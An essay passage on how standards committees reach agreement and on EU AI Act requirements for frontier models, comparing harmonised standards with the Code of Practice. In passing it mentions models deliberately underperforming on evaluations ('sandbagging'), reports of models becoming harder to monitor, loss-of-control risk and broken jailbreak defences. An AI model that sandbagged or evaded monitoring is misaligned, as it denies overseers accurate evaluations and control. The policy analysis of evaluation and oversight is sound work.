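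The mathematical version of this argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, Condorcet assumed that a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. He also assumed that the voters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

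Suppose 11 experts vote on whether a robustness test detects a certain fault, and each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority needs at least six correct votes, which has a probability of:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11, which is about 75%

With 51 such experts, the majority would be right about 93% of the time.

Standards committees usually need more than a simple majority, which changes what a vote tells an outsider. If the 11 experts need two-thirds in favour, the claim needs eight votes:

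| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 30% | 3% |
| Fails | 70% | 97% |

If the claim was as likely to be true as false before the vote, it is 91% likely to be true if it passes and 42% likely if it fails. Approval here is therefore strong evidence that the claim is true, while rejection is only weak evidence that it is false. The absence of a test from a standard's requirements doesn't show that the experts found the test useless.

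Some evidence suggests the same pattern at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) estimates that 60% of proposals there were good enough to publish, but that only a third of those survived review.

### Why real votes tell us less

Condorcet's result depends heavily on the experts voting independently. Suppose five of the 11 experts work for the same company and always vote together. The majority is then right only 62% of the time, hardly better than one expert. If seven of them have the same line manager, as one JTC 21 participant described, the manager decides every vote and the majority is right exactly 60% of the time.

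Experts with different employers can also make the same mistake because they have read the same studies. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that come from shared evidence, methods and assumptions.

In Dietrich and List's (2004) *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the truth influences jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. Adding jurors corrects individual mistakes in reading that evidence, but it can't correct evidence that is misleading. If you learned that the first ten jurors had all reached the wrong verdict, you would suspect that something in the evidence had misled them, and expect the eleventh to be wrong too.

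Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time and each expert reads it correctly two-thirds of the time. Each expert is still right 60% of the time, but a large committee does much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts:

| Number of experts | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 51 | 93% | 80% |
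| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Approaches 80% |

The original test results for the jailbreak defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke are a good example of misleading evidence. A hundred experts who relied on them would have agreed that the defences worked, and the agreement of a hundred more would have added almost no further evidence.

Adding members can make a committee less reliable if the new members know less. Three specialists who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 90% of the time. If eight people who are each right 55% of the time join them with equal votes, the majority is right 80% of the time. This supports the advice from ISO and IEC that national bodies without expert input should abstain. If a question is so misleading that each expert has a 40% chance of being right, the majority on a committee of 11 will be right 25% of the time.

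Condorcet also assumed that people vote for what they believe. But a national body may think a draft is technically sound and vote against it to get a concession, or support a weak test because its largest company already passes it. Even a member that cares only about the truth might not vote on its own evidence. Its vote decides the result only when nearly two-thirds of the others are in favour, so it may conclude that they probably know something it doesn't and vote with them.

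These calculations leave out discussion, which can help a lot. An expert who has found a fatal flaw in a test has only one vote, but in a meeting she can show the flaw to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation gives each person more sources to draw on while making the group's judgements more alike. The final vote count may therefore matter less than whether somebody brought new evidence and the others had time to examine it.

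### Consensus as a contest of waiting

Economists often assume instead that members know what they want and negotiate to get it. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a committee as a contest over who gives in first. The model was intended for bodies like ISO, whose definition of consensus the paper quotes.

In their model, two firms each propose a technology. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. They can't combine the designs or pay each other to agree, so both hold out until one concedes. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor receives W × q and the loser receives L × q. W is larger than L because the winner may own patents or have a product ready to sell. Farrell and Simcoe call the relative gap "vested interest":

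v = (W − L) / L

A firm that concedes gets a share of its rival's proposal, so the quality of its own doesn't affect its payoff. A firm that wins gets more if its own proposal is good. Firms with better proposals are therefore willing to wait longer before conceding. Because the better proposal wins, a bargain can also be evidence of quality, even though both firms are selfish and neither tells the other anything.

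The drawback is that value is lost while the firms wait. Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the winner gets twice as much as the loser, so v is 1. Their formula then implies that when a firm with quality q gives in, 1 − q² of the original value remains. If the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.5, 75% of the value is left, but at 0.9 only 19% is left, because both firms had strong proposals and fought for a long time over a small difference.

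A neutral outsider could do better by letting the firms argue for a while and then choosing at random, even without knowing which proposal is better. In this example, the best time to step in is when any firm whose proposal has a quality below one-third would have given up. By then only 11% of the value has been lost. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that this outsider could be a government agency that sets a deadline and is prepared to accept an agreement reached before it. The European Commission's power to write common specifications is similar, although the Commission would write its own text and has views about its content.

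The result that the better proposal wins depends on the assumption that firms hold out only because of their proposal's quality. Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms are often more eager than large ones to have any standard, so a contest of waiting may favour large firms' proposals. They also assume that both firms prefer either proposal to no standard. A company that would rather have no robustness standard could hold out indefinitely, and its patience would not be evidence of the quality of its arguments.

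### Suits and beards at the IETF

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, looked for signs of this kind of conflict in the IETF's archives. The IETF's early members were mainly academic and government researchers, but many companies joined as the internet became a business in the 1990s. If members were bargaining, having more money at stake should have made their disputes longer, while there is no obvious reason why more companies would slow down a group that was only looking for the best technology.

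The data covered 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. For each group, Simcoe calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses. Comparing this ratio with the time taken to agree would not have been enough, because more commercial groups might have worked on harder problems.

Simcoe dealt with this by using a control group. The IETF also publishes documents that it doesn't endorse as standards, such as descriptions of experiments. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. The delay grew with the commercial share for standards but not for the other documents. If commercial groups were slow because of difficult technology, both kinds of document should have taken longer.

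In the main estimate, each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard. Other ways of doing the calculation gave different figures:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Standards against other documents | 7.8 |
| The same, using only closely matched documents | 6.8 |
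| The same, within individual working groups | 5.4 |
| Main comparison, adjusted for documents that switched type during review | 12.3 |
| Standards only, without the control group | 4.2 |

The total effect could therefore be anywhere from about four months to a year, but always in the same direction. It was larger for applications such as messaging, where companies were inventing new products, than for the basic protocols, which were already settled.

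In the main estimate, standards by academic and non-profit authors took about five months longer than those in the control group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a negotiation, since a company can license a patent or give way on another standard in return for support. This result is less certain, because the difference within individual working groups fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. If it holds, consumer groups and trade unions in JTC 21 are probably at a disadvantage too, since they have even less to trade.

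The study is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees, but it doesn't show that the resulting standards were worse. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that standards that took longer received more citations. That could mean long arguments improved them, or that people argued longer about the important ones.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli used surveys of firms in the United States and Europe to study who wins these negotiations. They argued that firms need early information about proposals and a national system that can present a single position, as well as technical expertise and economic power. European countries, each with a single coordinated national body, tended to do better in ISO and IEC than the United States, where many standards organisations compete. Firms that lost had to pay to change their products.

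This advantage may be smaller in AI. Large US companies have staff in several European national bodies, so they can hear about European proposals as early as anyone. Büthe and Mattli still seem right, more generally, that a proposal can succeed because its supporters were well organised, and that an outsider who sees only the final text can't tell whether it succeeded for that reason or on its merits.

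### What carries over to AI

The IETF mostly wrote compatibility standards, which let different products work together. Agreement is a large part of what makes such a standard right. If every manufacturer uses the same plug, it hardly matters that another shape would have been slightly better.

A safety test differs from a compatibility standard because its ability to detect dangerous faults doesn't depend on how many countries approve it. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. Owners find out on the first day if two devices can't connect, but a hiring system that passes a weak test can reject the wrong people for years, and those people aren't on the committee. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, "quality" means value to the bargaining firms, so a test could win because it is cheap for both of them.

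Standards bodies do more than bargain. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) notes that economists have also modelled them as certification agents, among other things. A harmonised standard for the AI Act is closer to certification, since regulators presume that products meeting it are acceptable. Companies can then compete over how demanding the certificate is, which they have less reason to do when choosing a plug design.

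The bargaining research probably applies best to delay and to the advantages of patience. But nobody has done a study like Simcoe's on JTC 21, so it is unclear how much of its delay comes from commercial conflict.

### Should anyone expect consensus on AI risk?

One could argue that a consensus committee is the wrong place to decide these questions. Hadfield and Clark (2026) provide most of the premises for this argument in *Regulatory Markets*, though they don't make exactly this argument themselves. They say that many of the decisions involved in regulating AI are "deeply value-laden choices" about who should bear which risks, and that leaving them to industry standards creates a "democratic deficit". They also say that the methods for predicting and controlling AI behaviour largely don't exist yet. If committee members disagree about values and share little evidence, they have no obvious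 reason to converge, and they may all accept a text only because it is vague.

Jury theorems have the same difficulty with values, because they apply only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a test would catch 90% of a certain kind of error is such a question. Philosophers disagree about whether "how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable?" is one, and even those who think it is have little reason to believe that standards experts are unusually good at answering it.

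Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Elected governments would then make the value judgements, which is an improvement. But a government would still have to check whether a private regulator had kept discrimination or accidents below the required level. For rare failures, that again raises the question of how many tests are enough.

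The argument against consensus is also too broad. Committee members may never agree on an acceptable failure rate, but they should be able to agree on what a given number of tests can show, because that is arithmetic. Many disputes involve both kinds of question. Ana's opponents might believe that measuring reviewers gives unreliable results, or that it costs too much for the protection it offers. An experiment could settle the first objection but not the second.

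Defenders of standardisation can reply that an orderly compromise is better than no rule. Ho-Dac, a law professor and volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, offers a version of this argument in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The AI Act treats harm to fundamental rights as one of the main risks of AI, so a standard for reducing risk can't sensibly ignore those rights, though Ho-Dac acknowledges that some people think standards shouldn't deal with them at all. She argues that standards can help engineers understand what the law expects of them, and that using standards doesn't mean legislators have given up responsibility. She also accepts that valid criticisms of the process need an answer.

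This argument is convincing for rules that produce information. A requirement to record how many tests a provider ran would be useful even if its supporters and opponents agreed to it for different reasons, and the records might help settle the next dispute. The argument is less convincing for a vague requirement in a cited standard. The AI Act would still apply if the committee reached no compromise. A weak standard would shift the burden of proof onto the authority even if the provider had done very little, so a bad compromise could leave people with less protection than having no standard.

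### Signs to look for in a standard

Committees keep most of their discussions confidential, so an outsider usually has to judge the agreement from the text. Some features of the text make it more likely that evidence settled a question.

The clearest sign that a committee's agreement is evidence rather than a bargain is a reason that somebody else can check. If a standard requires 3,000 tests, it should include the calculation or cite the study behind the number. A long bibliography is much less useful if readers can't tell which source supports which requirement. A reproducible test also helps, because a laboratory that doubts it can try it instead of trusting the committee.

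Undefined adjectives suggest a bargain. Members who disagree about how much testing is enough can all accept "appropriate testing" and interpret it differently. A committee may also be bargaining when it leaves a threshold to the provider or puts disputed material in an informative annex, like the advice on fundamental rights in JTC 21's risk management draft.

None of these signs is proof. A committee can have good reasons to leave a threshold open, and an annex is a sensible place for a long example. A precise number can also be a bargain, such as 3,000 tests when one side wanted 1,000 and the other wanted 5,000.

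The signs that agreement is evidence can vary even within one subject, as in SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, on formal methods, has the most important sign, because a sceptic can check a proof regardless of who voted for the standard. But the radius the proof has to cover, meaning how much the input may change, is still open to bargaining.

The public draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, is more mixed:

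| Sign | What is in the draft | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons a reader can check | It recommends statistical methods because they cover more inputs, and admits that they can't guarantee the absence of failures | Evidence: both statements are correct |
| Reproducible tests | A laboratory can repeat a targeted test, but the draft has no minimum number of tests | Partly evidence: a small test and a large one could give different verdicts on the same system |
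| Undefined adjectives | Providers must test "meaningful" combinations of disturbances | Possibly a bargain, though a full list for every product would be impossible |
| Thresholds left open | Providers choose and justify the acceptable failure rate | Could be either, since the right rate depends on the product |
| Disputed matter moved to an annex | The draft gives no confidence level or maximum strength for an attacker, even as advice | No settlement to judge |

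A reader can reasonably rely on the draft's account of what statistical testing can and can't do. The draft doesn't say how many tests to run, and a reader can conclude much less from that omission. Members may have thought that no single number would suit every product, or failed to agree on one, or never discussed it. Whatever the reason, a provider that runs only 100 tests can't cite the committee's approval as evidence that 100 is enough.

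## What this means for frontier-model requirements

The company that sells the hiring system may rent access to a large language model and build its CV screening on top, instead of training its own model. JTC 21's standards would cover the hiring system, including how it handles typos, but not whether the underlying model can also help somebody break into a power company's network.

That second question is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The AI Act regulates them in a separate chapter, and neither committee has yet produced a harmonised standard for that chapter.

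### The legal basis

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in 2026, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model counts as having systemic risk. Article 54 generally requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

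The heavier duties are in the EU AI Act's *Article 55* and apply only to models "with systemic risk". In practice, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a threshold that may change, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) pointed out. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing
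- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The word "standardised" suggests that the legislators expected agreed protocols to exist. A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

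The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is not equivalent to a standard. According to the European Parliament, only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has incorrectly written that following the code brings this presumption.

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a harmonised standard could also give frontier developers a presumption of conformity. The article requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models it adds "as applicable", so it is arguable whether the Commission has to request them at all. By October 2026 the Commission had made no such request.

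The delay seems to be deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wants to see how the code works first, and warned that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. JTC 21's first AI Act standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. At that pace, a request made in December 2026 would produce a cited standard in about May 2030.

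Enforcement has started without a standard. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

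### What the committees have started

SC 42 has several projects that bear on frontier models. ETUC listed these in November 2025:

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems | Under development |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Guidance on the quality of generative AI's output data | Under development |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Reporting framework for AI incidents | Under development |
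| Amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 | Terms and concepts for AI agents | Planned |

SC 42 has since approved its project on evaluating large language models, and its testing group is writing the specification on red teaming. The incident framework is probably the closest match to a duty in Article 55. None of the titles mentions dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a weapon or escaping human control, although the guidance on generative AI might discuss them. The agent project was still at the stage of defining terms.

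The standards the Commission has requested from JTC 21 are all for high-risk systems, and the Technical Board's pause rules out any others for now. A national body that wanted a European standard on frontier risk would therefore have to persuade the Commission to request one or wait for the pause to end.

### How the Code of Practice was written

Article 56 of the EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. If the code wasn't ready by 2 August, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules instead, so companies that disliked the draft had little to gain from stalling.

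Three working group chairs (Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) and six vice-chairs led the drafting of the Code of Practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In their statement on the chapter, they describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

| | Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | EN 18286, quality management |
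|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen | Nine experts appointed by the Commission | A JTC 21 working group |
| Who could comment | Nearly 1,000 participants in the code process | Members of the committee, then the public through national bodies |
| Did every comment need an answer? | No | Yes |
| Who approved the text | The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents member states, assessed it | National bodies voted, then the Commission cited it |
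| Time taken | About nine months | Three years and five months |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for Article 17 |

Participants commented on successive drafts, but they had no vote and the chairs decided what to keep. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that including feedback "does not guarantee its inclusion in the final Code". They could also make large changes quickly. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for judging whether a company had kept its commitments. The chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. In a standards committee, a national body that wanted the indicators could have voted against the draft.

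A company that disagreed with the result could refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025. The code would still matter to that company because it also informs how the Commission judges the methods of companies that haven't signed, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

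The code was written impressively fast, but the comparison is a little unfair to the standards committee. Nine people who don't need a vote will nearly always finish before a committee that does. They were also writing for a few large developers, whereas EN 18286 has to work for any company that provides a high-risk AI system.

### What the code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other risks.

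For each of the four risks, the provider defines "risk tiers" based on what the model can do. A tier for cyberattacks might be "can break into a typical company network without human help". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider then explains why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, reassess the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

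AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group on AI governance, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Under the code, developers make that decision. Similarly, SC 42's robustness draft has the provider set its own threshold in advance and justify it.

The code is more demanding about the tests themselves. Evaluations have to be reproducible and valid, both as experiments and as a guide to the world outside the laboratory. Evaluators have to work at least as hard to bring out what the model can do ("elicitation") as the attackers in the relevant scenario would. They also have to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). Where appropriate, they get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

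Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no more dangerous than another that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must take the extra uncertainty into account.

Before release, the provider reports all of this to the AI Office, including the results of every relevant evaluation and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples can show that a model failed only because its tools crashed, which a summary score can hide.

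There are still large gaps. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Three civil society organisations and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

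Experts have begun to add detail to the general wording. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret one commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. Committees do similar work when they turn Article 15 into clauses, but national bodies vote on the clauses and not on the checklist.

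### US laws that refer to standards

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the clearest example of a US state law linking frontier models to standards. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

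SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach, so it doesn't oblige the developer to adopt any particular standard. A developer that does adopt one gets no presumption of conformity. But a developer that ignored a relevant SC 42 standard would have to publish a framework that showed the omission, and then follow that framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model.

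Colorado went further in a law that isn't about frontier models. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law for the private sector, with a duty of reasonable care to avoid discrimination. As passed in 2024, the law named ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission had found unsuitable for the AI Act, as one of the benchmarks for judging a company's risk management. A task force was finishing changes to the law in late 2025.

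SC 42's documents can therefore affect frontier developers without JTC 21 or a Commission request. They can also do so through the EU's code, whose signatories recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. Signatories must also report how far their security measures align with relevant international standards.

### Would committee standards be weak or late?

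Some premises of the argument for keeping frontier models away from consensus committees are stronger than others, and some also count against the code. The premises are that committees work slowly while models improve quickly, that a handful of developers have most of the expertise, that much of the evidence is secret, and that nobody agrees on how to measure a dangerous capability. On this argument, a committee would produce a standard that is weak, late, or both.

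**The procedure is too slow.** This is largely true of harmonised standards. The Commission requested the first ones in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. By the time it cited one, in October 2026, the questions had changed. The open letter described a "seismic shift" in systemic risk during 2026, when new models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems attacked European IT systems. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A committee that started work on frontier risk in 2023 might well have written nothing about either.

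Defenders of committees can reply that standards about process go out of date slowly. A rule to write down the threshold before running the test would still make sense in 2030, while a rule to use a particular cybersecurity benchmark might be useless within a year, once every model gets full marks. The best example is the code's requirement for at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, because it moves up automatically as models improve.

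The rules that last longest tend to be those that leave the most to the provider. A requirement to define a risk tier that the model has not yet reached will never go out of date, because the provider chooses the tier's threshold. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds.

Technical specifications are another option, since they need less agreement than a full standard. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that SC 42 can also revise its documents early. A specification can't give a presumption of conformity in Europe, though a Californian developer could cite one in its framework. This route is probably faster, but the European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, and SC 42 would have to work unusually quickly to match that.

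**A few developers have the expertise.** Fort rates a broad membership like SC 42's low on expertise and responsiveness but high on legitimacy. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but JTC 21's shortage of technical experts is consistent with the low rating for expertise. If only a few companies have run serious tests on frontier models, their employees will write most of the first draft, and other members will have trouble telling technical objections from commercial ones.

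The code had the same problem, but its chairs handled it somewhat better because they could listen to developers without letting them draft the text. Developers still apply the code, though, and they know more about their models than the regulator does.

Fort proposes bringing in the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Their staff have technical expertise and no product to sell, and the institutes already work with each other across borders. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fort suggests that safety thresholds for frontier models might suit a small group of like-minded governments (the EU and the ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration), while SC 42 could work on subjects where broad participation matters more, such as shared methods for interpretability.

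This division of labour is sensible, but it gives an institute little power in a committee. An expert from the British institute could join JTC 21 through BSI, but would be just one member of the working group and of the British mirror committee. The American institute has no such route to a European vote. The smaller group also excludes China, so its thresholds would not bind some developers whose models might worry other countries.

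Committees work by circulating documents, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. They can circulate a study of typos in CVs, but they shouldn't send experts from 51 countries a full account of how a model helped somebody plan a biological attack. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep results private, and Article 78 requires the AI Office to treat what they submit as confidential.

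The AI Office may therefore end up with the best collection of frontier evaluations in Europe but be unable to show it to the people writing the standards. Institutes can help by publishing what they learned about methods without the dangerous details, such as how much a model's score rose when testers gave it better tools. Committee members would still have to trust the institutes about the underlying results, so their agreement would add little further evidence.

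The strongest premise is that there is no agreed measure of dangerous capability. In June 2026 GovAI published a report proposing a common standard for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse, which suggests that developers didn't already have one. A committee can't make a test reliable by voting for it. It can also make things worse by choosing a poor test, since companies will then train and evaluate their models with that test in mind.

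JTC 21's definition of "state of the art" can exclude the latest research, which might add to the difficulty. Article 55 requires evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art. If the committee used its own definition in a frontier standard, the standard could leave out the newest ways of eliciting a model's capabilities. These are often the most important, because they show what an attacker will be able to do a few months later.

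The missing measure is not a reason to prefer the code, however, because the code lacks one too and leaves it to the providers. The lack of a measure is also less of an obstacle for some kinds of standard. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST listed shared practices for testing and evaluating AI among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. GovAI wants providers to use a standardised format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks. Agreeing on a format is much easier than agreeing on a safe score, and comparable reports would give a later committee something to base a score on.

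**International agreement spreads adoption.** This is the best reason to use a committee despite its drawbacks. Faveri and colleagues describe companies that operate in several countries and don't know which principles and standards to follow. The national standards bodies of the United States, China and much of Europe have already reviewed any text that SC 42 approves, and other legislators can refer to it instead of writing their own. The code is European, so a developer that doesn't sell in Europe can ignore it.

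Wide adoption is valuable only if the text is good, though, and a weak harmonised standard on frontier models could do damage. Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published, so a vague standard could replace a more demanding code and still give companies the presumption of conformity. Recital 117 of the Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, offers some protection because it refers to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable. Article 55 doesn't specify whether providers could keep using the code for their other duties if a standard covered only one, such as cybersecurity.

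The argument is right that a harmonised standard for frontier models would be late. Its claim that the standard would have to be weak is less convincing, because that depends on what the Commission asks for. A request for acceptable risk levels would probably produce compromises like those in the robustness draft, while a request for test methods and reporting formats would have a better chance of producing a strong standard.

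### When is a dangerous-capability evaluation sufficient?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network without human help. The developer builds a realistic copy of such a network and lets the model try 50 times. The model fails every time, and the developer concludes that the model hasn't reached the dangerous tier.

If the attempts are independent, 50 failures show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 5.8%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all 50 attempts. An attacker who runs that model 300 times has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Because copies of a model are cheap to run, even a low success rate can be dangerous.

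The testers' methods may be a bigger problem than the number of attempts. If another team gave the same model better tools and more time, it might succeed in five attempts out of 50, and the first result would then have measured the testers' skill as much as the model's.

Ana wants rules requiring providers to report the highest success rate consistent with their results and an outside team to try to improve on the developer's elicitation. Her opponents reasonably object that each attempt is expensive, that the right number of attempts depends on the task, and that outside teams increase the risk of leaks.

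| Stage | Committee route | Code route |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | JTC 21 needs a request from the Commission; in SC 42, Ana's national body can propose a project | The chairs have already written the text; Ana can suggest a change when the AI Office reviews it |
| Writing the rule | The working group answers her comments and looks for wording that most members accept | The drafters decide, after consultation |
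| Approving it | National bodies vote, and the Commission checks a European standard before citing it | The AI Office and the AI Board assess whether the code is adequate |
| Applying it to the 50 attempts | The provider shows that it followed the standard | The provider justifies its evaluation in a report to the AI Office |
| If the AI Office is unconvinced | It has to show that the provider still falls short of the Act | It can ask for more information, evaluate the model itself and impose fines |

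If the dispute goes to a committee, the working group will most likely settle it before anyone has tested the model in question. Judging by the robustness draft, the group might agree on "the provider shall justify the number of attempts" and put Ana's calculation in an informative annex. Once the Commission had cited that text, a developer that made 50 attempts and gave a plausible justification for that number would have the presumption of conformity. The Commission could refuse to cite the text because it left too much room for arbitrary choices, but then the working group would have to reopen the dispute.

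The code already includes most of Ana's second rule, since it requires outside evaluators and serious elicitation. It doesn't include her first, because Samwald and colleagues specify no number of attempts or confidence level. Their most concrete figure is at least 20 business days, which they give as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That helps prevent rushed testing, but a team could still make only 50 attempts in that time.

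The code therefore moves the decision to the AI Office, which must decide from one developer's report whether 50 failures were enough. The Office can consider how realistic the network was and how hard the testers tried, which no general standard could do as well. But its reasoning may stay confidential, so the next developer might learn nothing from it, and Ana could not find out whether the Office had noticed the 5.8%.

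The AI Office could fix this most quickly by publishing guidance on this point, like the Commission's report on responsibility within companies. Otherwise, Ana's best opportunity is the first review of the code, due by summer 2027, about three years before a harmonised standard is likely. She would have no vote, and nobody would have to answer her comment.
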